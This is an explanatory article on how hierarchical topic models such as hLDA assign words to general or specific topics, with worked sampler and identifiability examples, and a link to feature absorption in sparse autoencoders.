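# How hierarchical topic models divide words between general and specific topics, and what this says about feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

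## What is a hierarchical topic model, and how does it assign a word to a level?

A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of texts. It represents each document as a mixture of a few themes, which an algorithm infers from the words alone. A hierarchical topic model arranges these themes in a tree, with general ones near the top and specialised ones further down. A document can draw on themes at several levels, so the algorithm has to infer whether each word came from a general theme or a specific one. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar question when they use a tool called a sparse autoencoder, because either a general feature or a specific one could represent the same content.

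### The flat case: latent Dirichlet allocation

Here, a document is a sequence of words, and a corpus is a collection of documents. A topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary. Each word has a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Even the most probable words in a topic usually have low probabilities. In an example from Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, a genetics topic has "gene" at 0.04 and "dna" at 0.02.

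The simplest topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It takes the form of a recipe for producing documents at random. Nobody thinks that people write this way. The recipe is useful because one can run it backwards, from the words on the page to the topics that probably produced them. For each document, the recipe first draws a set of topic proportions, $\theta$: say 60 percent genetics, 30 percent data analysis and 10 percent evolution. Then, for each position in the document, it draws one topic according to those proportions and one word from that topic. Word order plays no part. With $K$ topics $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, the probability that a given position holds the word $w$ is

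$$p(w \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, \beta_k(w).$$

The document-level prior on these proportions is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the proportions tend to be, and values below 1 favour documents made up mostly of a few topics. A common extension puts a second Dirichlet, with parameter $\eta$, on the topics themselves. When $\eta$ is small, this topic-word prior favours topics with most of their probability on a few words.

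LDA assigns a topic to each word occurrence in a document, whereas ordinary clustering assigns the whole document to one topic. A word can also be probable under more than one topic. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, use the example of "bank", which goes with "money" and "loan" in one topic and with "river" and "stream" in another. So even a flat topic model has to use the other words in the document to infer the topic of an occurrence of "bank".

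Blei and colleagues describe LDA as a "three-level hierarchical Bayesian model", but those three levels are the corpus, the document and the word. LDA's topics form a flat list, with no tree or other relation connecting them.

### A tree of topics

Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, replaced the list with a tree. Their model is hierarchical LDA, or hLDA. Suppose for the moment that the tree already exists and has $L$ levels. The recipe then runs as follows:

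1. For every node of the tree, draw a topic from the topic-word prior.
2. For each document, draw one path, a chain of nodes from the root down to a leaf.
3. Draw the document's proportions over the $L$ levels of that path.
4. For each position in the document, draw a level from those proportions, then draw a word from the topic at that level of the path.

The level drawn in step 4 is the level allocation of that word occurrence. If $c_\ell$ stands for the node at level $\ell$ of the document's path, the probability of a word looks almost the same as before:

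$$p(w \mid c, \theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \theta_\ell \, \beta_{c_\ell}(w).$$

An hLDA document can use only the $L$ topics on its own path, so the sum runs over those topics rather than over every topic in the corpus, as it does in LDA. Every path includes the root topic, so all documents share it.

A toy corpus from the same paper illustrates this. Its vocabulary has 25 terms, which Blei and colleagues lay out as a five-by-five grid, and each topic is a bar of cells on the grid. The root topic is the bottom bar, and its two children are the leftmost and rightmost bars. The left one has two subtopics and the right one has one. The tree has six topics in total, but each document mixes only three: the root, one of its children and one of that child's subtopics.

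The four steps don't specify how general a topic is. Step 1 draws the root topic in the same way as a leaf topic, and no rule marks "the" as a broad word or "synapse" as a narrow one. The nodes differ in which documents can contain words drawn from them. Any document can contain words from the root, but only documents whose paths pass through a second-level node can contain words from that node, and fewer still can contain words from a given leaf. *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) states that it gives no formal definition of a topic's level of abstraction, and leaves it to emerge from patterns of word use in the corpus.

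In their worked example, they fitted a three-level tree to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, and marked the level of each word in one abstract, on the maximum-flow problem in networks. Function words such as "the" and "of" are at the root, along with "method" and "known"; "algorithm", "time" and "paths" are in the middle topic; and "network", "vertex" and "graphs" are in the leaf topic. Most of these assignments match what a reader would choose by hand, but "original" and "efficient" are in the leaf topic, although neither is a specialised word. "Paths" is in the middle topic while "path" is at the root, since the model treats the singular and plural as unrelated vocabulary items. The levels reflect how words are used in these abstracts, which only roughly matches how general or specific their dictionary meanings are.

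The 2007 paper also changes step 3. The original model has a fixed number of levels and a Dirichlet prior over their proportions, while the later one allows paths of unlimited depth and sets the proportions by "stick-breaking", in which the root takes a random fraction of the document, the next level takes a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Two parameters control how much goes to the general levels and how closely each document follows that pattern. For the journal abstracts, though, Blei and colleagues limited the trees to three levels to make them easier to display.

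hLDA places a prior over trees, the nested Chinese restaurant process, so the number of branches doesn't have to be fixed before seeing any data. In the analogy that gives the process its name, a city has many restaurants, each with infinitely many tables, and each table has a card naming another restaurant. A tourist starts at the root restaurant, picks a table, goes the next evening to the restaurant on that table's card, and repeats this at each level. The restaurants are the nodes of the tree, and the tourist's route is a document's path. At each restaurant, the tourist joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of earlier tourists who sat there, and starts a new table with probability proportional to a parameter $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 1$ and four documents have already passed through the root, three to child A and one to child B, the fifth goes to A with probability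 3/5, to B with probability 1/5, and to a new child with probability 1/5. Popular branches tend to grow, but a new document can always open another one, so the tree expands with the corpus.

### Where the idea came from

The 2007 hLDA paper credits Hofmann's *The Cluster-Abstraction Model* (1999) with the principle that general topics belong near the root and specialised ones near the leaves. Hofmann's model learns from raw text how groups of documents are related in a hierarchy, and at the same time organises keywords by how abstract they are. Hofmann fitted it with a version of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden variables and re-estimating the parameters.

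In their first paper on hLDA, Blei and colleagues say that, for a given tree, the model can be viewed as a "fully generative version" of Hofmann's. The LDA paper's criticism of probabilistic latent semantic indexing, another of Hofmann's 1999 models, best shows what "fully generative" means. That model gives each training document its own list of topic proportions but has no account of where the proportions come from. The number of parameters therefore grows with the corpus, which makes overfitting more likely, and there is no natural way to assign a probability to a document outside the training set. A prior on the proportions addresses both problems. The nested Chinese restaurant process then adds a way to choose the tree, which Hofmann's hierarchical model had left aside.

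### Revising one word at a time

Only the words are visible, so fitting the model means finding topics, paths, proportions and levels that could plausibly have produced the corpus. There are far too many combinations to try them all. One corpus in the first hLDA paper, a set of abstracts from the machine learning conference NIPS, has 208,896 words. With three levels, the number of possible level allocations alone has nearly 100,000 digits.

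Gibbs sampling gets around this by changing one thing at a time. Griffiths and Steyvers, in *Finding scientific topics*, give the procedure for LDA, and the first version of hLDA uses the same kind of step with the choice narrowed to the topics on the document's path. The sampler starts from some initial guess about the level of every word occurrence. It then takes a single occurrence, removes it from all the running counts, and holds everything else fixed. For each level $\ell$ it computes a weight:

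$$\text{weight}(\ell) = (n_{d,\ell} + \alpha) \times \frac{n_{\ell,w} + \eta}{n_{\ell} + V\eta}.$$

Here $n_{d,\ell}$ is the number of other words in the document currently assigned to level $\ell$. Across the whole corpus, $n_{\ell,w}$ is the number of times the word $w$ is currently assigned to the topic at level $\ell$ of the document's path, and $n_\ell$ is that topic's total over all words. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first factor measures how much the document uses the level, and the second measures how typical the word is of the topic there. The sampler draws a level at random in proportion to the weights, adds the occurrence back to the counts at its new level, and moves on to the next occurrence.

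In an invented example, the word "response" appears in a neuroscience abstract, with $V = 1{,}000$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Of the abstract's other 100 words, 50 are at the root, 30 in the middle topic and 20 in the leaf topic.

| Topic | Words of the abstract there | All words in the topic | Of which "response" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 50 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 30 | 9,900 | 200 | 0.620 |
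| Leaf | 20 | 900 | 5 | 0.107 |

The sampler assigns this occurrence of "response" to the middle topic about four times in five, to the leaf topic about one time in seven, and to the root about one time in fifteen. The root is the least likely, even though half of the abstract's words are assigned to it, because "response" makes up such a small share of the words the root topic produces. Since the sampler draws a level from these probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, it may assign the same occurrence to the leaf topic on the next pass.

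Each draw changes the counts used in later draws. Once the sampler has assigned many occurrences of "response" to the middle topic, it is more likely to assign others there, in this document and elsewhere. Griffiths and Steyvers say LDA tends to compromise between using few topics per document and using few words per topic, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ control the balance. Steyvers and Griffiths tested the sampler on 16 documents that mixed a money topic with a river topic, each of which gave equal probability to three words. After 64 passes from a random start, the sampler estimated the probabilities of "money", "loan" and "bank" in the money topic as 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39, compared with true values of one third each.

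In hLDA, a second kind of step holds the levels fixed and redraws the document's whole path. The sampler draws from every existing path and every possible new branch, with probabilities that depend on how well each option's topics fit the document's words and how probable the restaurant process makes it. The algorithm alternates between the two steps, usually for thousands of passes, and discards the early passes.

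The sampler can still get stuck in a poor arrangement that no small change improves, so in the first hLDA paper, Blei and colleagues restarted it 25 times at random and kept the best run. On artificial corpora generated from five known tree shapes, they found the exact tree between 30 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the shape, and were never off by more than three nodes. These results don't measure how many words were assigned to the right level, which is harder to get right because two topics on the same path can both give a word a reasonable probability.

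### A similar question inside neural networks

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language model. An activation is a list of numbers, $x$. The encoder turns it into a longer list, $f(x)$, in which most entries are zero and none is negative. Each entry is called a latent, and it fires when its value is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, $d_i$. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each latent's direction by its value and adding up the results: $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$, where $b$ is a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, while a sparsity penalty, or in some designs a hard limit on the number of active latents, pushes it to use as few latents as it can. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives one common form of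 this training objective from a continuous relative of LDA, under simplifying assumptions. However, the standard SAE has no tree, and its training imposes no hierarchy on the latents (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026, *Tree SAE*). Concepts in text can still be general or specific. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of punctuation marks and commas. When the text contains a comma, a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent could both fire, each representing part of the content, or the "comma" latent could fire alone, with the punctuation content built into its own decoder direction. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement because it uses fewer latents. The general latent may then fail to fire on commas while still firing on other punctuation, a failure known as feature absorption.

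## Why do common words collect at the root?

hLDA's recipe treats "the" like any other word, yet "the" ended up at the root of the trees that Blei and colleagues fitted to scientific abstracts. In their 2007 paper, which came out as a journal article in 2010, Blei and colleagues attribute this to "statistical pressure in the posterior". The posterior is the probability distribution over topics, paths and levels, given the words of the corpus.

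They start from the fact that every path includes the root. Stick-breaking also tends to give the early levels a large share of each document, so the root topic has to account for much of every document, whatever its subject. A root topic full of neuroscience words would fit the neuroscience abstracts well but all the others badly, so the best root topic gives high probability to words that are useful in every document. Topics further down cover smaller and smaller groups of documents, so they can specialise in the words that each group shares.

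This argument relies both on all documents sharing the root and on the document-level prior favoring it. A small invented example can separate these two factors by keeping the shared root but using a prior that doesn't favor it.

### Two documents and three arrangements

In a small example, a tree has a root and two child topics. The document on the left branch consists of 10 uses of "the" and 10 of "neuron". The document on the right branch consists of 10 uses of "the" and 10 of "market". These three words are the whole vocabulary, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The document-level prior is uniform, so every root share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely in advance.

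Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Training of Hierarchical Topic Models*, give the formula for the probability of a complete arrangement, meaning one level for every word in the corpus. With the paths held fixed, it is

$$p(\text{words}, \text{levels}) = \prod_{d} \frac{B(a_d + \alpha)}{B(\alpha)} \times \prod_{t} \frac{B(b_t + \eta)}{B(\eta)}, \qquad B(x) = \frac{\prod_i \Gamma(x_i)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_i x_i\right)}.$$

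$a_d$ lists how many of document $d$'s words are at each level, and $b_t$ lists how many times each vocabulary word is in topic $t$. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers. The uniform prior corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ at both levels.

The first product, over documents, is the probability of the levels. The second, over topics, is the probability of the words given those levels, which is easier to understand one word at a time. The first "the" in an empty topic has probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. The next has probability 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, because the topic already contains one "the". The twentieth has probability 0.99. A topic that contains only one distinct word therefore soon gives that word a probability close to 1, while a topic that mixes two words equally can never give either much more than one half.

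Three arrangements are worth comparing:

| Arrangement | Root topic | Each child topic | Probability of the levels | Probability of the words given the levels | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-word root | 20 "the" | 10 of its special word | $6.6 \times 10^{-14}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Empty root | nothing | 10 "the", 10 of its special word | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-18}$ |
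| Special-word root | 10 "neuron", 10 "market" | 10 "the" | $6.6 \times 10^{-14}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{-23}$ |

The shared-word root is about 382 times more probable than the empty root, about 7.5 million times more probable than the special-word root, and about 100 million times more probable than a root with all forty words. So "the" belongs at the root, while "neuron" and "market" stay in the topics below it.

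The shared-word and special-word roots both put ten words of each document at each level, so their level probabilities are identical. They differ only in how many different words the root contains when two documents share it. The shared-word root contains only "the", while the special-word root contains both "neuron" and "market", so half of its probability goes to a word that a given document never uses. This difference is enough to make "the" the general word in this example, even though the model has no information about its meaning or grammar.

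The shared-word root has a smaller advantage over the empty root because only one of the two parts of the formula is higher for it. The word probabilities are about 13 trillion times higher with the shared-word root, since each of its topics has a single word. The level probabilities are about 34 billion times higher with the empty root. Under a uniform prior, a document is as likely to have no words at the root as to have ten there. But there is only one way to have none and 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty words are at the root, so any particular choice is much less probable. Dividing 13 trillion by 34 billion gives the shared-word root's overall advantage of 382 to 1.

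The shared-word root and the empty root fit the documents equally well. A child topic that is half "the" and half "neuron" produces the same kind of text as an even mixture of a root containing only "the" and a child containing only "neuron". The odds of 382 to 1 come from the priors, mainly from the preference for topics with few words. Lengthening the documents from 10 uses of each word to 100 therefore raises the odds only to about 15,000 to 1. The special-word root fits worse, and with the longer documents the odds against it become a 62-digit number.

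Extra branches make much more difference than extra length. Suppose there are ten documents on ten branches, each with 10 uses of "the" and 10 of its own special word. A root containing "the" is now favoured over an empty root by about $10^{16}$ to 1, because an empty root would require ten copies of "the", one in each child topic. So the sharing part of Blei and colleagues' argument can work by itself, at least when $\eta$ is small, without a prior that favours the root.

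The Gibbs sampler from the previous section can reach this arrangement one word at a time. Suppose the root is empty and the sampler resamples one "the" in the neuroscience document. It has a 3.4 percent chance of moving to the root, the same as a "neuron" would have. If the "the" moves, each "the" in the other document then has an 8 percent chance of moving up, against 0.8 percent for each "market". Moving a "neuron" up instead would not have made any word in the market document more likely to follow, because only "the" occurs in both branches. Once all twenty occurrences of "the" are at the root, the odds that any one of them stays there when resampled are 93 to 1.

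### What the root contains in real corpora

The first test on real text came in 2003, when Blei and colleagues fitted a tree to 1,717 NIPS conference abstracts from 1987 to 1999, using a vocabulary of 1,600 terms. They gave the model no list of function words, but the eight most probable words in the root topic were "the", "of", "a", "to", "and", "in", "is" and "for". Below the root, one topic covered neuroscience and another covered machine learning, though a few function words, such as "we" and "on", were prominent in the machine-learning topic.

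In the 2007 paper, Blei and colleagues repeated the exercise on 536 *Journal of the ACM* abstracts from 1987 to 2004. They kept only the 1,539 terms that occurred in more than five documents, which removed rare words but not common ones and left about 68,000 words of text. The fitted tree had 25 topics, with "the", "of", "or" and "and" at the root and subfields such as databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking at the second level. They also fitted a tree to 1,272 abstracts from *Psychological Review*. It had 52 topics, again with function words at the root and behavioural, social and cognitive psychology below.

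Blei and colleagues' evidence in each case is a printed tree with a handful of top words per topic. They didn't count what share of function-word occurrences were at the root, but the trees show function words collecting there in different fields. In a flat LDA model that they fitted for comparison, function words were scattered across the topics.

A much larger tree has a different kind of common word at its root. In *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) fitted hLDA to 131 million web pages from the ClueWeb12 crawl. They took about 30 percent of the crawl at random, kept pages of 50 to 500 words and cut the vocabulary to 100,000 terms. The fitting took 50 machines seven hours and produced a tree with five levels and 1,722 topics. They describe the root as containing "the most commonly used words shared by all the documents".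 In the version Chen and colleagues published in 2018, the root's top words are "news", "email", "free", "online" and "business".

None of these is a function word, and neither "the" nor "of" appears in the parts of the tree that they print. They had probably removed function words before fitting, although they don't mention it in either paper. If so, the root filled up with the next most widely shared vocabulary, the stock phrases of commercial web pages. This fits the pooling argument, which applies to any word that many branches share, whatever its grammatical role. The ClueWeb12 tree therefore isn't evidence that hLDA finds function words at a large scale.

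### How much did the priors put in by hand?

Blei and colleagues chose the priors for their printed trees. They say they fitted these trees with corpus exploration in mind, and that someone exploring a corpus might try various settings until the tree meets their needs. They name $\eta$ and the two stick-breaking parameters, $m$ and $\pi$, as the most influential settings.

The fraction that stick-breaking takes at each level has a Beta distribution with parameters $m\pi$ and $(1-m)\pi$. Its average is $m$, which must lie between 0 and 1, while $\pi$ can be any positive number and controls how closely documents follow that average. Blei and colleagues sometimes swap the two. In one passage they give $\pi = 0.5$ and $m = 100$ as examples of large values, and in another they call both values $m$. Only $m = 0.5$ and $\pi = 100$ fit the definitions. In *hlda-cpp*, a C++ version of the software,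 Jamieson (2019) describes a mean and a scale that play the same roles. One of Blei and colleagues' sampling formulas also has $1-m$ where the definitions require $m$, but the two are equal at $m = 0.5$.

With these values and three levels, the prior expects half of each document at the root, a quarter in the middle and a quarter at the leaf. It favours only the root, since the middle and the leaf have equal expected shares, although Blei and colleagues call this a strong bias towards the higher levels. The bias is strong because the prior keeps the root's share close to half, with a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. The prior counts as much as 100 extra words per document, 50 of them at the root, while the journal abstracts average about 127 real words. If a 127-word abstract had no words at the root, the next word would still have a 22 percent prior chance of going there.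 In a two-level tree with a uniform prior, the chance would be below 1 percent.

Strictness also has a large effect on the two-document example. The uniform prior there is equivalent to $m = 0.5$ and $\pi = 2$. Raising $\pi$ to 100 while keeping the average share the same increases the odds for the shared-word root over the empty root from 382:1 to about 450 billion:1. A document with nothing at the root is no longer as plausible as an evenly split one, so the empty root loses most of its advantage on levels.

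Lowering the root's average share has the opposite effect. With $m = 0.05$ and $\pi = 100$, the prior concentrates near a root share of one twentieth of each document, and the empty root is favoured by about 350 million to 1. Chen and colleagues point out that when the root's share is close to zero in a two-level tree, hLDA becomes an ordinary clustering model. Each cluster then needs its own copy of "the". Common words are therefore drawn to the root only when the prior allows a large enough share of each document to come from it.

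Whether common words collect at the root also depends on the topic-word prior. In the example, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the empty root about 19 times as probable as the shared-word root. At $\eta = 1$, every possible topic over the three words is equally likely under the prior, so a child topic that mixes "the" with "neuron" is no longer penalized much. The exact value of $\eta$ at which the preference switches wouldn't carry over to a vocabulary of realistic size, but the example shows that sharing the root doesn't by itself guarantee that common words collect there.

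For the trees printed in their paper, Blei and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2.0 at the root, 1.0 in the middle and 0.5 at the leaves. They built in the assumption that general topics are broad, explaining that these values encourage many terms in the high-level topics and progressively fewer further down.

These values also affect small topics more than large ones. In the sampler, $\eta$ works like a number of imaginary occurrences of each vocabulary word. With 1,539 terms, that adds 3,078 imaginary words to the root and about 770 to each leaf. If the corpus followed the expected shares, the root would have around 34,000 real words, and the imaginary ones would lower a frequent word's probability there by less than a tenth. The remaining 17,000 or so real words would be split among twenty or so leaves, giving each around 850, and the imaginary ones would cut a frequent word's probability nearly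 in half. A leaf is therefore a poor place for another copy of "the", for a reason that doesn't arise in the small example.

These settings reserve a large share of the words for the root and make it suitable for a long list of terms, but the corpus determines which terms go there. The text can also move the root's share away from its expected value under the prior. In the maximum-flow abstract from the previous section, about two thirds of the words that Blei and colleagues mark with a level are at the root, well above the expected half.

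Blei and colleagues show no tree with the same $\eta$ at every level and a loose prior on the shares, so it's harder to say how much the function-word result depends on this particular combination of settings. Chen and colleagues come closer in their smaller experiments on news articles and NIPS papers, where the document-level prior treats all four levels alike but $\eta$ still falls from the root downwards. They report how well those trees predict unseen text but don't show the root topics.

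Blei and colleagues also ran one experiment on the journal abstracts in which they inferred $\eta$, $m$ and $\pi$ from the data and removed the limit of three levels. The most probable trees then had about 140 topics instead of 25. They used these trees to compare hLDA's predictions with LDA's but didn't print the trees' topics, so it isn't clear whether function words still collected at the root with priors inferred from the data.

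## When is it ambiguous whether a word belongs to the parent or the child?

Under the Gibbs sampler's rule from the first section, the odds that a word goes to a parent topic instead of its child are

$$\frac{p(\text{parent})}{p(\text{child})} = \frac{n_{d,\text{parent}} + \alpha}{n_{d,\text{child}} + \alpha} \times \frac{\hat\beta_{\text{parent}}(w)}{\hat\beta_{\text{child}}(w)}, \qquad \hat\beta_\ell(w) = \frac{n_{\ell,w} + \eta}{n_\ell + V\eta}.$$

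Suppose "model" makes up 20 percent of the parent topic and 40 percent of the child. In a document that draws equally on both topics, the odds that an occurrence of "model" belongs to the parent rather than the child are 1 to 2. In a long document with four times as many words assigned to the parent as to the child, the odds are about 2 to 1. A word is therefore ambiguous when its probabilities in the two topics are comparable, because the rest of the document can then make either topic the more likely source.

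The second factor compares frequencies, not counts. Blei and colleagues call it a smoothed frequency but give only the numerator. *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2021) gives the whole fraction. The denominator matters because a large topic contains more of almost every word. In the earlier example of "response" in a neuroscience abstract, omitting the denominator would cut the leaf topic's chance from one in seven to one in 83.

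### Odd placements in real abstracts

Some words in the maximum-flow abstract are assigned to levels that are hard to justify by meaning. "In" and "along" are at the root, "into" and "toward" are in the middle topic, and "out" is in the leaf topic.

The abstract's single use of "tree" is also assigned to the middle topic, more because of the abstract's path than because of how general the word is. Another topic in the fitted hierarchy has "trees" and "tree" as its top two words, but it isn't on this path, which ends at a topic about graphs. "Tree" therefore had to go to one of the three topics on the path.

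Words that occur more than once in the abstract are at the same level each time. All three uses of "algorithm" are in the middle topic, and both uses of "original" are in the leaf. The sampling rule makes this likely, since two occurrences of a word in the same document have nearly the same odds. The assignments may still be uncertain, because Blei and colleagues show a single state of the sampler, close to the most probable one they found, and a single state doesn't show whether a word's odds were 55 to 45 or 1,000 to 1. Counting how often each word is assigned to each level over many passes would distinguish the two cases.

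Odd placements are more likely in small topics, because one chance use there counts for as much as several in a large topic. Suppose one use of "out" in another abstract is already assigned to the leaf. With the topic sizes estimated in the previous section, the smoothed frequency of "out" in the leaf is then about 0.09 percent. The root would need about 32 uses of "out" to reach the same frequency. For the maximum-flow abstract, about eight would be enough to make the two topics equally likely, because more of its words are assigned to the root than to the leaf.

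The NIPS tree in Blei and colleagues' first paper has similar cases. Besides the "we" and "on" in its machine-learning topic, one of the leaf topics has "any" and "if" among its top eight words. One possible reason is that fields use these words at different rates. Suppose "we" made up 1 percent of the words in neuroscience abstracts and 2 percent in machine-learning abstracts, and both kinds of abstract drew the same share of their words from the root. If the root supplied more than the 1 percent, "we" would be too frequent in the neuroscience abstracts, so the machine-learning topic would have to supply the rest. "We" would then belong at both levels. This is only a guess about their tree, because Blei and colleagues don't report the rates.

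In this example, the word's rate in the neuroscience abstracts limits how much of the word the root can supply, but the root could supply less. Each child topic could include the word instead, and sometimes the documents would look exactly the same.

### Two trees that produce the same documents

Consider an invented vocabulary of four words and a tree with a root and two children. Every document takes exactly half of its words from the root. Here are two possible sets of topics:

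| Topic | the | model | neuron | policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, root | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree A, left child | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tree A, right child | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tree B, root | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree B, left child | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tree B, right child | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

In tree A, the frequency of "the" in a left-branch document is half of 0.8, or 0.4. In tree B, it is half of 0.4 from the root plus half of 0.4 from the child, which is also 0.4. Both trees give left-branch documents that are 40 percent "the", 30 percent "model" and 30 percent "neuron", and right-branch documents that have "policy" in place of "neuron". The topics are not identifiable, because no number of documents could show which tree produced them.

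The two trees assign words to different levels, though. In tree A, the root generates every "the" and one third of the uses of "model". In tree B, the root generates every "model" and half of the uses of "the". Only the levels of "neuron" and "policy" are certain, because each word is missing from one branch and so can't be in the shared root.

Trees A and B are also the two ends of a continuous range. Moving any amount of "the" up to 0.4 from tree A's root to both children, and the same amount of "model" from both children to the root, gives a tree that fits equally well. A topic-word prior with $\eta = 0.1$ favours the two ends, where each child gives one of the shared words zero probability. It favours tree A over tree B by a factor of only about 1.4, and more documents of this kind wouldn't change that.

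If the root's share is unknown, even more divisions are possible. The root could supply nothing, with each child holding a full copy of its branch's vocabulary. It could also supply as much as 70 percent of every document, covering every occurrence of "the" and "model" and leaving each child with one word.

### What changes when documents use the root to different degrees

Real documents don't all take the same fraction of their words from the root, and this variation helps. Under the same two trees, left-branch documents with different root shares would contain these percentages of each word:

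| Root share | Tree A: the / model / neuron | Tree B: the / model / neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 / 36 / 48 | 40 / 12 / 48 |
| 50% | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| 80% | 64 / 24 / 12 | 40 / 48 / 12 |

In tree A, documents with less "neuron" have more "the". In tree B, they have the same amount of "the" but more "model". The frequencies of words from the same topic rise and fall together across documents, which can reveal the words' level.

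In general, we can find the root topic geometrically by treating each document as a point whose coordinates are its word frequencies. A document with root share $t$ is at $t\,\beta_{\text{root}} + (1-t)\,\beta_{\text{child}}$, so the documents on each branch lie on a straight line through the root topic and that branch's child topic. Two different straight lines can cross only once, so the root topic is where the two branches' lines cross. This requires documents long enough to measure the frequencies well, at least two different root shares on each branch, and a root and two children that don't all lie on one line.

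The crossing point doesn't determine where the children are. Suppose tree A is correct, root shares range from 20 to 80 percent, and we replace the left child with a blend of 20 percent root and 80 percent old child. The new child is 16 percent "the", 36 percent "model" and 48 percent "neuron". It is on the same line, and every left-branch document is still a mixture of it and the root, with a smaller root share than before. A document that was half root is now 37.5 percent root, and a quarter of its uses of "the" now come from the child. In general, a child can absorb some of the root's content without changing the documents, as long as the root's share of the blend is no larger than the smallest root share on that branch.

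We need a further condition to rule this out. Statisticians face the same problem when they know a mixture and one of its components and want to find that component's share of the mixture. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives the standard condition, irreducibility, and credits it to Blanchard and colleagues (2010). Here it requires that the child contain no hidden portion of the root, which means that the root must use at least one word that the child never uses. The root's share of a document is then the smallest ratio we get by dividing each root word's frequency in the document by its frequency in the root topic. For the half-root document, the ratios are 0.4/0.8 for "the" and 0.3/0.2 for "model", and the smaller one gives the correct answer of one half.

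Irreducibility is an assumption about the topics, and we can't confirm it from the documents. If the child contained 16 percent "the", the true root share would be 37.5 percent, but the formula would still return one half because it always gives the root the largest possible share. A model in which children inherit their parents' words violates irreducibility by design.

If the child also has a word that the root never uses, one branch can be enough. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) studies two unknown distributions that are observed only through two different mixtures of them, like the root and child in two documents with different root shares. It shows that the two distributions can be recovered if they are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture that includes the other. This condition is also necessary, in a certain sense.

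However, exclusive words don't help if the shares never vary. The root has an exclusive word in both trees, "the" in tree A and "model" in tree B. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (2016) requires the distributions to be jointly irreducible, which extends the same idea to more than two distributions, and the mixtures to combine them in linearly independent proportions. When every document is half root, there are only two distinct mixtures of three topics, so the second requirement fails. Adding left-branch documents that are 80 percent root would meet it. Once the topics are known, joint irreducibility makes each document's shares unique, as *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) points out.

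### Published results for topic trees

Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024) wrote in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models* that, as far as they knew, no one had explored whether a whole topic tree is identifiable. They studied a model close to hLDA, with a finite tree and a Dirichlet prior that treats all levels of a path alike. They proved that the tree and its topics are identifiable when documents are long and some regularity conditions hold.

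Their proof uses the same kind of geometry. The topics on each path are the corners of a shape that contains all the documents on that path. When two paths share a topic, their shapes share that corner. With two levels, each shape is a line segment with the root at one end. The prior doesn't favour any level, so the root is distinguishable only because every path shares it.

This is consistent with the example of trees A and B, where the root's share is fixed at one half and so doesn't follow a Dirichlet distribution. Under a Dirichlet prior, a large enough corpus contains some documents with almost no words from the root. These documents lie next to the child topic and show where the segment ends, so the child can be recovered even without exclusive words. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar condition in earlier work on LDA, which required enough documents near the boundary of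 the shape. They also cite a result that three words per document are enough for LDA if the topics are linearly independent and the sum of the Dirichlet's parameters is known. That sum controls how much the shares vary around their average, so this result also requires knowing something about the variation.

A strict prior on level shares leaves little variation to learn from. Under the setting Blei and colleagues used for their printed trees, about 95 percent of documents would have a root share between 40 and 60 percent. About one in 75 billion documents would have a root share below 20 percent, compared with one in five under a uniform prior. The topics are still identifiable in theory, but no real corpus would be large enough to contain the documents needed to locate the child topics.

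Real text may not follow the prior, and a strict prior makes the model discount real variation. If 80 percent of the words in a 127-word abstract were known to come from the root, the prior would pull the estimated share down to about 67 percent. So a strict prior helps settle how many words go to the root but makes it harder to tell which ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the sets of topics on the paths determine the tree completely if every topic above the leaves has at least two children. If a topic has only one child, the two are on exactly the same paths. Swapping them doesn't change which documents can use them, and under a prior that treats levels alike, neither order is more probable. In the five-by-five grid corpus from Blei and colleagues' first paper, one of the second-level topics has a single subtopic. They generated that corpus with level shares skewed towards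 the higher levels, so the two topics have different average shares, which provides another way to tell them apart.

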